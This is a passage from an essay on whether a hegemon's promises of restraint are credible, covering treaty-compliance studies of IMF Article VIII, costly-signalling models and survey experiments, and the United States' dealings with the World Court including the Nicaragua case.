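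For a more systematic test, Downs and two colleagues read fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten referred to a specific sanction, a fine, a sanctioning procedure or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, significant at the 1 per cent level.

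This correlation is strong, but it shows less than it first appears to. The researchers measured depth by how much members' behaviour had changed since they signed. That includes changes that would have happened without the treaty, such as a switch to a cheaper and cleaner technology, which the definition of depth is supposed to exclude. Downs himself calls the measure "admittedly crude". The correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. States may attach sanctions to demanding agreements, the sanctions may produce the change in behaviour, or public alarm about a serious problem may lead to both. And because the United States had signed every agreement in the sample, the sample excludes treaties that were too demanding for Washington.

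Oil tanker regulation is a better illustration because the rules changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and a ship without the right certificate could be kept in port, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, so owners had good reason to avoid them, but Downs and colleagues cite research that found almost perfect compliance. An expensive rule can therefore work if breaking it reliably costs more. It is hard to think of a comparable penalty that anyone could impose on a hegemon.

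The theory does not require frequent punishment. Downs points out that a threat that works never has to be used, so rare sanctions are consistent both with enforcement that matters and with enforcement that doesn't. Downs and colleagues also make a large concession at the end of their paper, where they say that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement put together, particularly in trade. This leaves room for Jervis's view that institutions could slowly change what states want, but the compliance record will look the same if a government's wishes changed for other reasons.

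### Article VIII: one rule, two kinds of member

The selection problem would be easier to solve if some states had accepted a rule and otherwise similar states had not. The International Monetary Fund comes close to offering this comparison. According to *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), the Fund's founding treaty required members to set a fixed value for their currency (until 1977), use a single exchange rate and keep their current account free from restriction. The last duty, in Article VIII, means that if a company has to pay for imports or a borrower owes interest abroad, the government must let them have the foreign currency. Many members could not do this at first, so the Fund let them keep their existing restrictions for as long as they liked. A government chooses when to accept Article VIII and cannot formally withdraw afterwards.

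Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to test whether accepting the rule made governments less likely to restrict payments. In the raw data, governments that had accepted it restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent) for those that had not. But governments that accept the rule also tend to have healthier economies, so Simmons estimated a statistical model that accounts for economic growth, the balance of payments, currency reserves, swings in export and import prices, borrowing from the Fund and the time since the government last imposed restrictions.

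Most of the gap disappears, but some remains. For an otherwise average country one year after its last restriction, the probability of restricting payments is 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The effect peaks at about 27 percentage points after two years and has almost disappeared after six. Simmons attributes it to reputation, because investors and suppliers prefer to deal with governments that keep their word, and a government that has just lifted its restrictions most needs to show that it will. The Fund itself doesn't seem to enforce the rule, since members that borrowed from the Fund were more likely to break it.

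Two of her other results also bear on the American case. Governments were much more likely to break Article VIII when others in their region were doing so, perhaps because investors find it hard to punish everyone at once. Democracy made no difference to compliance once she controlled for the strength of the rule of law, which made a large difference. Courts and stable property rights therefore seem to matter more than elections, at least in this field, whereas Ikenberry argues that democracies are especially good at binding themselves.

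Simmons acknowledges in a note that her estimates don't model the choice to accept Article VIII. Von Stein (2005) takes up that choice in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using the same data to examine what governments did before they signed. The share restricting payments began to fall about four years before signing, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of governments that had already signed. This is partly because the Fund generally encouraged members to accept Article VIII only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions.

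Signatories may also differ from other governments in ways that no economic variable captures. For example, a new finance minister who believes in open markets will probably both lift restrictions and sign the treaty. A researcher using a standard model would then mistake the effect of her beliefs for an effect of the treaty. von Stein dealt with this by estimating three equations together: one for whether a government signs, one for whether signatories restrict payments and one for whether non-signatories do. She allowed the unexplained part of the first equation to correlate with those of the other two. For signatories, the correlation was −0.53. Governments that were keener to sign than their circumstances would predict were also less inclined to restrict payments, which is consistent with the minister example.

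Once von Stein had allowed for this, between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared, depending on how long ago the government had lifted its restrictions. In the first year, the commitment still reduced the probability of new restrictions by 13 percentage points. In the second year it had virtually no effect, although the standard model's estimate for that year was its largest, at 23 points. She concludes that Article VIII mostly screens governments rather than constraining them. The effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that would not comply, so outsiders can learn something about a government from its membership even if membership does little to change it.

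Another possible explanation for the fall in restrictions before signing is that governments behaved well early because they knew they would soon be bound. Von Stein finds this less plausible, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, when governments would have had a new reputation to protect. Also, long before signing was in prospect, the governments that eventually signed already behaved differently from those that never did. But she thinks the Fund may have helped earlier, by encouraging the conditions in which governments could open their economies and sign.

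Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection is a problem, but argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. They instead used matching, comparing governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and found effects close to those Simmons had originally reported.

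Neither side has a decisive answer. Matching makes two groups alike only in the factors researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about the others. Her own method is meant to account for those unmeasured factors, but it has to assume that they take a particular statistical form. Her estimate still leaves some effect in the first year, which counts against the most sweeping version of the critique, that such rules never change anything. Even the larger estimates don't show how states behave when core stakes are threatened, because a shortage of foreign currency rarely threatens them.

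### American influence over IMF lending

The Article VIII studies treat the Fund's rules as fixed, so each member either keeps them or breaks them. The United States can also influence how the Fund treats other countries. The Fund usually lends in instalments and is supposed to stop paying if the borrower doesn't make the reforms it promised. The political scientist Randall Stone has studied when the Fund actually stops.

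In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), Stone found that in the 1990s the Fund enforced its conditions less strictly against African countries with influential friends among its rich members. His indicators of influence included American aid, membership of organisations linking former colonies to France or Britain, and voting in the United Nations. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he made a more general argument about the leading state. In ordinary times, the United States leaves the Fund largely to its staff and formal procedures, which give other members a real say. When it has a strong interest in a particular borrower, it uses informal influence to take control temporarily.

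None of this would show up in a compliance record. Washington does not need to break a rule, vote against one or ask for an exemption if it can persuade the Fund's management to go easy on a friendly government. The restraint is real while little depends on it and gives way when the hegemon cares enough, as the critique predicts. It also gives way well before core stakes are involved. Keeping a friendly government solvent may matter a good deal to the State Department, but American survival does not depend on it.

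Stone's own interpretation is less bleak. In his account, other members put up with American intervention because it is occasional and because they would rather have the United States inside the Fund than outside. If it intervened all the time, the Fund would lose its credibility and the others would have less reason to take part, so the United States has a reason to hold back in ordinary cases, even when it would prefer a different result. This still fits the cheap-restraint critique, because the United States accepts results it dislikes when the sacrifice is small and uses informal influence when the sacrifice would be too great. The evidence is also limited. Aid and voting records are only rough measures of American interest, and the countries that score highly on them may differ from other borrowers in ways that also affect how the Fund treats them.

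### One hegemon in a world of ordinary states

Most of this research is about ordinary states. In the data that Simmons used, the United States can account for at most 31 of 3,100 country-years, one for each year from 1967 to 1997. She lists it among the 38 members with a perfect record, along with Canada, Switzerland and Kiribati. If a state never imposed restrictions, we cannot tell from its record how much pressure it would have taken to make it do so. Critics most often cite the American decision in 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold, but the data record no American breach that year because the study does not cover that exchange.

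We can't assume the average effect applies to the United States either. If Simmons is right, governments complied with Article VIII because they feared that investors would take their business to a more reliable country. The country that issues the world's main reserve currency has less reason to worry about this. Selection is probably stronger as well, because a hegemon can help write a treaty before deciding whether to join, while an ordinary state decides whether to join one that others have largely written. The vetoes and escape clauses that Ikenberry lists come from this drafting stage, which studies of signatures and compliance don't cover.

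Better statistics would not solve the problem, because there has been only one hegemon since 1945. A researcher can estimate a treaty's effect on Zambia by looking at similar countries that did not sign. No country resembled the United States in 1950, so there is no comparison to show what it would have done without the treaties it signed. Von Stein advises those who study individual cases to look at how a state behaved well before it signed, and at why it signed when it did. For the United States, Keohane's forty inconvenient commitments are a better place to look than the thousands of agreements it never wanted to break.

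## When a concession reveals what a powerful state intends

A minister in Paris or The Hague in 1950 had to decide how far to rely on the United States. He had no comparison group and could judge only from its words, its conduct since the war and its latest offers. Signalling theorists study this kind of problem, trying to work out which acts reveal something about a state's intentions and why most reveal very little.

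### Two kinds of strong state

Suppose that a strong state is either moderate or predatory, and its neighbours do not know which. A moderate state would rather deal with them on agreed terms than dominate them, while a predatory state would dominate them if it found the consequences acceptable. The neighbours cannot find out by asking, because both kinds would claim to be moderate. They can learn only from an act that a moderate state would take and a predatory one would not. Theorists call such an act a separating signal.

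The idea comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability can still learn something about it from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students would have found the degree too hard to be worth getting.

Suppose either kind of state values its neighbours' trust at 20, in whatever units its leaders use to compare gains and losses. It will make a concession if it would lose less than 20 by doing so, and refuse if it would lose more.

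| Cost to a moderate state | Cost to a predatory state | Net gain to each | Who makes the concession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 15 and −10 | Only the moderate state |
| 2 | 8 | 18 and 12 | Both |
| 18 | 19 | 2 and 1 | Both |
| 25 | 40 | −5 and −20 | Neither |

If a state makes the concession by which a moderate state would lose 5 and the other kind 30, its neighbours can conclude that it is moderate. They learn nothing from the concession with losses of 2 and 8, since either kind would have made it. The concession with losses of 18 and 19 is also uninformative, although a moderate state gives up nearly everything it hopes to gain, so a visible sacrifice can mislead neighbours.

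If *T* is the value of trust, and *c*ₘ and *c*ₚ are the costs to the moderate and the predatory state, a concession separates the two when

*c*ₘ < *T* < *c*ₚ.

Whether a concession reveals a state's intentions depends on *c*ₚ, what the concession would cost the kind of state that others fear. The moderate state's cost only has to be low enough for it to make the concession.

Proponents of the cheap-restraint critique should therefore ask what a predatory America would have given up by accepting the same terms, rather than what the United States gave up, which is their usual question. Even if Schweller is right that American governments did not want to dominate their allies, the allies could have learned something about American intentions from a promise not to do so, provided that a government that did want to dominate them would have refused to make it.

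Much of the postwar settlement fails this test, because a predatory government could also have willingly joined a Security Council where it held a veto and signed agreements full of escape clauses. Ikenberry's own list of these vetoes and escape clauses may therefore damage his argument more than any proof that Washington found the rules convenient. The promise to exchange dollars for gold is a better candidate for a separating signal, since it would have hampered a government that planned to print money for foreign wars.

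In the example, both kinds of state value trust equally, but an actual predatory state may value it more, because unsuspecting neighbours are easier to exploit. If trust is worth 35 to a predatory state, it will accept a loss of 30 to gain it, and the concession in the first row no longer distinguishes the two kinds of state.

Real signals also seldom separate moderate states from predatory ones perfectly. Suppose the neighbours at first think a powerful state is equally likely to be either, and that every moderate state would make a certain concession but only one predatory state in four would. After seeing the concession, they should put the chance that the state is moderate at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80 per cent, up from 50 per cent. The remaining one-in-five chance that it is predatory may still be too high for a country whose survival is at stake.

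### Sunk costs and tied hands

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, which it bears at once whether or not it later keeps its word, or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. The usual example of a sunk cost is sending troops to a border, and the usual example of tied hands is a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. Fearon admitted that pure sunk costs are rare. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money but also improves the chance of winning.

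Fearon was writing about threats, and sunk costs work differently when a state wants to show restraint. If a strong state burned money, it would lose the same amount whether it was predatory or restrained. If being trusted were worth 20 to both kinds of state, both would burn 15 and neither would burn 25, so burning money would reveal nothing about which kind it was. A sacrifice is informative only if it hurts a predatory state more, for example by destroying the bases from which it would have attacked.

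Tied hands can separate the two more cheaply. Suppose a strong state signs a treaty not to seize a neighbour's port, with a penalty for doing so. A moderate state expects to keep the treaty and therefore to pay nothing. A predatory state can either keep it and give up a port worth 30, or take the port and pay the penalty. It will choose whichever costs less, so

*c*ₚ = the smaller of the penalty and the prize.

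If the penalty is 50, the predatory state loses 30 by signing, which is more than the trust is worth, so it will refuse. If the penalty is 8, it will sign the identically worded promise, gain its neighbours' trust and take the port later. The penalty is the weak point of a hegemon's promise because a hegemon is hard to punish.

Unlike a pure sunk cost, tied hands can also change what a state does later. In von Stein's terms, a sunk cost can at best screen governments, and what outsiders learn from it may be out of date after the next election. The penalty that ties a state's hands also applies to the next government, if someone is still willing and able to impose it.

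Fearon doubted that leaders could tie their hands for long. In a crisis, the leader who made a threat is usually still in office when the time comes to carry it out. Over decades, leaders and circumstances change, and he thought that sunk costs might then be the only feasible signal. This is a problem for a hegemon, whose promise of restraint is worth little unless it lasts for decades.

### Reassurance in steps

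Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, modelled how states that distrust each other might come to cooperate. In the usual set-up of such models, as Yoder (2026) describes it in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, each of two states chooses whether to cooperate or defect, for instance by arming against the other. A moderate state most prefers that both cooperate, but a predatory state most prefers to defect when the other cooperates. The worst outcome for either kind is to cooperate when the other state defects.

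Trust matters even between two moderate states. Suppose each receives 4 if both cooperate, 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both defect and 1 if it alone cooperates. If *p* is the probability that the other side will cooperate, a moderate state expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from defecting, so it should cooperate only if *p* is at least one half. Two moderate states that each put *p* at 40 per cent will both defect, and each will probably take the other's defection as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

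Kydd's solution is to start with a less important agreement. Two states might sign a trade treaty first, and move on to a security treaty once each has seen the other keep it. But keeping the trade treaty shows good intentions only if a predatory state would have been tempted to cheat. Suppose cheating would lose such a state trust worth 20. If it would gain 8 by cheating, it will keep the treaty and wait for a better opportunity. If it would gain 30, it will cheat at once and reveal that it is predatory, though its partner may be badly hurt. The first agreement is therefore best when it is important enough to tempt a predatory state to cheat, but not so important that its partner couldn't survive the cheating.

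Kydd wrote in 2005 that states would always have signals available that could distinguish moderate states from those that were not. So if reassurance failed, the natural interpretation was that at least one side had not been moderate. Critics who are unimpressed by America's record on tariffs are in effect saying that trade tempted it too little to reveal much about its intentions.

### Two more kinds of cost

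Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two ways. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately and unconditionally, but incurs the cost of tied hands later and only if it breaks its word. Separating these two differences produces four types. Quek called the two missing ones installment costs, which fall due in the future whatever the state does, and reducible costs, which the state incurs immediately but can recover, wholly or partly, by keeping its word.

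Most of his examples concern threats or promises to defend an ally. The last column of the table gives invented examples of the same costs in a promise of restraint.

| Type | When does the state pay? | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Backing a threat | Backing a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a base in a country it has promised to defend | Scrapping warships |
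| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it then pays nothing | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for dropping | A treaty that lets partners impose tariffs after a breach |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base every year | Hosting foreign inspectors every year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it then recovers some or all of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly to fight | Converting an arms factory to a civilian use that pays only if the state stays disarmed |

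Most real signals combine several types. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which is expensive both to build and to run. He roughly estimates that running one in a NATO country costs $260 million a year. Unlike with a sunk cost, the state may be able to stop paying installments, so outsiders will discount a promise of future ones unless something else, such as a penalty, holds the state to it. But outsiders can also watch whether the installments continue. If a new government stops admitting inspectors, for example, its neighbours learn a good deal about its intentions.

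Reducible costs may explain why gestures that require little sacrifice sometimes work. When John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of personnel at its base at Guantanamo Bay. The evacuation did not improve American chances in battle, but it would have made a war less painful, so it made more sense if he was prepared to fight. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received this report just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

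### Do people respond to cost?

In December 2017 Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one type of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). He then asked how likely X was to carry out its threat, and scored the answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

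| Type of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised the score by 0.85 points compared with a costless threat, and tightly tied hands raised it by 0.46. A small cost of either type did not help, which fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. With installment costs, the difference between a costless threat and a high-cost one could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both steps.

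The zero-cost column is a reason for caution, because its averages run from 3.11 to 4.45 even though a threat that costs nothing is the same threat however it is described. Since Quek assigned people at random, this gap of 1.34 points probably comes mostly from his wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. The average for reducible costs also rises steeply partly because it starts low, and at the highest cost it is no higher than the average for tied hands.

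Quek gave his participants a number for the cost, but a government judging a hegemon has to estimate it, and the dispute over cheap restraint is largely about how high that cost is. All four experiments also concerned threats, so they show at most that people take these types of cost into account. They don't show that a costly promise of restraint would reassure people.

People may also misjudge which costly signals are informative. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted a promise more often when sending it had required more effort, although those who sent such promises were not significantly more trustworthy. The theory predicts this lack of difference, because the effort is probably about as hard for dishonest people as for honest ones. Quek (2016) found the opposite mistake in an experiment. Players he had given more resolve were more likely to pay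 a sunk cost, so the payment was informative, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they saw it.

### Does power make a promise harder to believe?

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat needs a promise to go with it. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) applies this idea to the nuclear negotiations with Iran and argues that a coercive demand depends on credible assurances as well as credible threats.

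Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, add that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. A stronger state can more easily carry out a threat, and it can also more easily make another demand after the first has succeeded. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which Cebul and his co-authors say arguably broke its word.

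To test their argument, they surveyed 1,028 American adults in March 2018. Participants imagined advising their government in 2025, when China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens to pressure American forces if it does not. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a deal with Vietnam over another group of islands for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more.

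When China was the stronger power, participants rated its threat 0.40 points more credible on a five-point scale and its promise 0.18 points less credible. A record of restraint made the promise 0.34 points more credible and had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility. It also made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. The record appeared to help about as much when China was strong as when it was weak.

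This supports Ikenberry's view that a powerful state can gain from restraint, since restraint can make the state easier to believe without making it less frightening. But the effects are modest. Knowing China's record accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how people judged its promise. In this scenario, power also made participants more willing to give in overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. A hegemon that wants only obedience might therefore do better to expand its navy than to show restraint.

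The version in which China pressed Vietnam for more also combines disregard for a past agreement with aggressive behaviour. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tried to separate the two with a survey of 1,515 American adults. Every participant read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the country had earlier committed to peace or military restraint, and that others could view the build-up as a breach.

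Among those who read about China, this extra information reduced the share who would be likely to believe its future commitments from 31 to 13 per cent. For Japan, the share fell only from 84 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. On a four-point scale, credibility fell by 0.40 for China and 0.17 for Japan, a difference too large to be chance. Breaking a promise of restraint therefore seems to damage a state's credibility even when the conduct is the same, but among American observers it damaged a rival's credibility more than an ally's.

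That could weaken the penalty on a hegemon, since many of the governments judging it are its allies. The comparison is imperfect because a stronger Japan may benefit the United States, while a hegemon's broken promise may hurt the ally judging it. The penalty was also narrow, since Takei found that the information had practically no effect on whether people thought the United States should work with China on other issues.

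His results also need some caution. In the group that read about China's commitment, only 17 per cent correctly answered a later question about whether the text had mentioned it. Some participants were unsure whether "committed" referred to the past promise or to current behaviour. The results were similar when he excluded those who answered wrongly.

Voters at home might also punish a leader who breaks a promise of restraint. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and it would make the promise harder to break. Jack Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but Makito Takei and Philip Paolino failed to reproduce the result in 2023. People abroad also have to be able to see the penalty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans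 and found that people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader would suffer at home for backing down. Nobody has shown that they expect a similar penalty for breaking a promise of restraint.

### From survey participants to governments

Random assignment lets researchers change one thing at a time. Historians cannot do this. When the United States was strong, for example, it was also a democracy with a common enemy and a lot of money to lend. The surveys are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can take a state's past restraint into account when they judge its promises.

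It is unclear whether cabinets do so to the same extent. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that elites are more patient than the public and better at thinking through an opponent's next move. They expect the effects among policymakers to be in the same direction, though perhaps different in size. Their results were similar among the participants who most resembled policymakers. Quek cites another study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did.

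This makes it less likely that the direction is wrong, but survey participants still differ from governments in several ways. A government has intelligence reports, long experience of the other side and officials who disagree with one another, and it can wait or ask for a better offer. It may also lose its independence if it trusts the wrong country, a risk that participants don't face. All three of the main surveys also used Americans, who have seldom had to depend on the restraint of a much stronger neighbour.

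The surveys also measure only whether observers believe a state's promises, and observers can believe a promise that a hegemon would break once keeping it would damage its interests.

### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

A leader who fully intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it in public. If voters would punish her for backing down, only a bluffer has to worry. Yoder argues that states seldom have such a convenient way to prove that they are moderate, because the acts that scholars usually recommend are costly to moderate states too:

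- A state that cuts its forces or passes up an easy expansion is weaker against third parties.
- Arms control and economic dependence reveal moderation only if the terms favour the other side, since a predatory state would gladly accept terms that favoured itself.
- Defensive weapons may be a wasteful purchase when offensive ones protect the country more cheaply, and outsiders often cannot tell them apart.
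- Contributions to an international institution cost money even if a state likes the institution, and it may prefer to let others pay.

In the numerical example, *c*ₘ is therefore rarely zero, and in a dangerous world it may rise from 5 to 25. A moderate state will then refuse the concession, and outsiders who take its refusal as proof of bad intentions, as Kydd's optimistic view might encourage them to do, will be wrong. For the same reason, Washington's refusal to give up some freedom of action during the Cold War is weak evidence of predatory aims.

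Strength makes a concession safer for a hegemon, but it can also make the concession less informative. A hegemon can cut its forces by a tenth without much danger, but if it is strong enough, a predatory hegemon could make the same cut and still dominate its neighbours. To be informative, the cut would have to be deep enough to hinder domination, and by then it might alarm a moderate hegemon too.

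Yoder identifies two further difficulties, the first of which is timing. A rising state has good reason to behave well while others are strong enough to stop it, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do later. The same applies to any state or company that expects AI to make it much stronger. A state reveals most about its intentions at the peak of its power, when it faces the fewest constraints. The restraint the United States showed in the 1990s should therefore be better evidence of its intentions than its restraint during the Cold War.

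The other difficulty is that a state may be accommodating on one issue and not on another. Kydd's sequence assumes that good behaviour over trade is informative about security, but a state may keep a trade treaty because it cares more about something else. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and read conflict on one issue as a sign of wider hostility. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to the Americans than to the British. Once these were settled in its favour, the two countries turned out to have largely compatible aims elsewhere.

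Yoder claims that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, not that it is impossible. He accepts that how often states use each type of signal is an empirical question, and his argument relies mainly on signals that other scholars have proposed.

He mentions one remedy that weaker states can use themselves: keeping up some opposition whatever the strong state does. The earlier numbers show why this might work. A moderate state would lose 2 by making the concession and a predatory state would lose 8, so the concession was uninformative when both could gain trust worth 20 by making it. If the neighbours keep some of their defences and alliances, their trust might be worth only 7. A moderate state would still make the concession, for a net gain of 5, but a predatory one would refuse because it would lose 1. Weaker states can therefore learn more from a small concession if they offer less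 in return, though a moderate state then also gets less than it deserves.

### Five questions to ask about a promise of restraint

The following questions for judging a powerful leader's promise draw on the signalling models, the experiments and the research on compliance, though none of these scholars offers such a checklist. The questions apply to a company as well as to a state.

1. *What would the leader have done without the rule?* This asks about the depth of cooperation, for which plans and budgets from before the rule are the best evidence.

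2. *What does the rule cost the kind of leader others fear?* To answer this, outsiders have to work out what a predatory leader would want to do over the next decade and whether the rule would get in the way. If it would not, a predatory leader could accept the rule too, and accepting it shows nothing.

3. *Has it held when it hurt?* One real sacrifice is more informative than many years in which nothing tested the rule. A new promise has no such record, so more depends on the other answers.

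4. *What does leaving or reinterpreting it cost, and who decides?* A predatory leader compares the penalty with the prize and chooses whichever costs it less. If the leader can decide for itself that an exception applies, the penalty may be close to zero even though the text looks strict.

5. *Does that cost keep pace with the leader's power?* A penalty of 30 deters a leader that would gain 25 from breaking the rule. If its power doubles and the gain rises to 50, the same penalty no longer deters it. The penalty may also shrink as the leader grows stronger, because the partners who were supposed to impose it can no longer afford to.

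## Cases in which restraint stopped where the cost rose

The five questions about a promise of restraint are easier to answer if we know what officials thought they were giving up at the time. American records are good enough to attempt this for the World Court, biological weapons, and the treaties on ozone and climate. In each case the United States accepted limits that required little of it and escaped or refused those that required more. A critic would pick these cases for that reason, so we can't use them to estimate how often the United States behaves this way. They do show roughly how much a limit had to require before the United States escaped or refused it.

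### The World Court

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its authority. A state can accept that authority for a single dispute, or it can file a declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction, which lets any other state that has filed one sue it without its further consent. President Truman's declaration reached the United Nations on 26 August 1946, after two-thirds of the senators present had voted for it, according to *The United States Accepts the Optional Clause*, an editorial of the time.

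Truman's declaration appeared to be serious self-binding, since it let even a country with a tiny army take the United States to court. But it had exceptions, including one for matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States. That exclusion is normal, and on its own it would have left the Court to decide which matters were domestic. Senator Tom Connally of Texas had the words "as determined by the United States of America" added, and Colonel LeGro of the US Army War College notes that they went into the declaration unchanged. They allowed the United States to decide for itself whether many of the cases against it could go ahead.

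*The International Court of Justice and the Interpretation of Multilateral Treaties* reproduces a further exception, which covered disputes under multilateral treaties. The Court could hear such a dispute only if every treaty member that its decision would affect had joined the case, or if the United States specially agreed.

The United States invoked the Connally reservation against Switzerland in the 1950s, when Switzerland sued over shares in an American company that Washington had seized during the war as enemy property. Washington said it had determined that the sale of the shares was a domestic matter. The Court instead dismissed the case because the Swiss owner had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts. In his *Interhandel* dissent, Judge Lauterpacht (1959) argued that a state which decides for itself whether an obligation applies to it has not taken on a legal obligation,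 and that the American declaration was therefore void.

The Senate's reservation protected the United States from unwelcome lawsuits, but it also made the country's own lawsuits easier to block. The American declaration applied only towards states that accepted the same obligation, so any country the United States sued could invoke the American exceptions. In 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, and the United States took Bulgaria to the Court. Bulgaria answered that it had determined the matter to be domestic, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

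### Nicaragua's suit

The declaration became inconvenient in 1984. The Reagan administration was arming and paying the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had arranged the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April the secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote that the declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states or arising from events in the region. He wanted the change to take effect at once, although the declaration required six months' notice to end it. Nicaragua sued three days later. Its lawyers included Abram Chayes (International Court of Justice, 1984), who later argued, in work with Antonia Handler Chayes, that states generally try to keep their treaties.

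In 1984 the administration argued that Nicaragua's own 1929 declaration had never properly taken effect. It also relied on the Shultz letter and on the exception for multilateral treaties. It did not rely on Connally's eight words, which would have meant claiming that mines in a foreign harbour were an American domestic matter. Some lawyers had been willing to stretch the words about that far. *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* reports, and disputes, a claim that the words would protect the United States if another country sued over its use of irritant and anti-plant chemicals in war.

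These arguments were serious. Robert Jennings, a British judge of the International Court of Justice, examined each of them in his opinion, and he was one of five judges out of sixteen who thought the two declarations gave the Court no jurisdiction. The majority disagreed, holding in November 1984 that Washington had to give the six months' notice it had promised. It also found a second basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 friendship treaty.

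In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice. It gave notice in May to end the two countries' friendship treaty, and in October to end its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court continued without it and ruled on 27 June 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contras and mining the harbours, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The Court's own summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, records that the judges voted eleven to four to apply the exception for multilateral treaties. They therefore could not judge American conduct under the UN Charter, and instead used customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

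A country that wins at the Court can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance in October 1986 and never paid. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after an election brought a friendlier government to power.

There is little sign that the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States changed American policy. Two days before it, the House of Representatives had voted to give the contras another 100 million dollars, and it was Congress that cut off military aid in 1988. A predatory government could have signed the 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction as readily as Truman did, because it could still decide which disputes were domestic, withdraw on six months' notice and veto enforcement in the Security Council. The penalty for defiance was mostly embarrassment,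 which did not increase as American power grew.

Still, Shultz would have had no reason to write his letter if the declaration had meant nothing. The notice period applied at a bad moment for the administration and led to a public judgment that it had tried hard to avoid. Keeping the rule would have had a real cost, and when that became clear the United States left. Officials worried about Soviet and Cuban influence, and some described Central America as vital. But Nicaragua had about three million people and could not threaten American survival or military primacy, so it would have ranked some way down any list of core stakes written in advance. The United States abandoned restraint well before the point that the narrow version of the critique predicts. Stone found something similar in American influence over IMF lending.

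### A loss the United States accepted

While the Nicaragua case was under way, the United States was also before the Court in a dispute with Canada over who owned the sea and seabed in the Gulf of Maine, between New England and Nova Scotia. Both countries mainly wanted Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground that might also have held oil, and the United States claimed all of it. They had agreed to let a panel of five judges draw the line, and in October 1984 the panel gave most of the bank to the United States and the north-eastern part to Canada. New England fishermen lost valuable scallop grounds, and the American government accepted the result.

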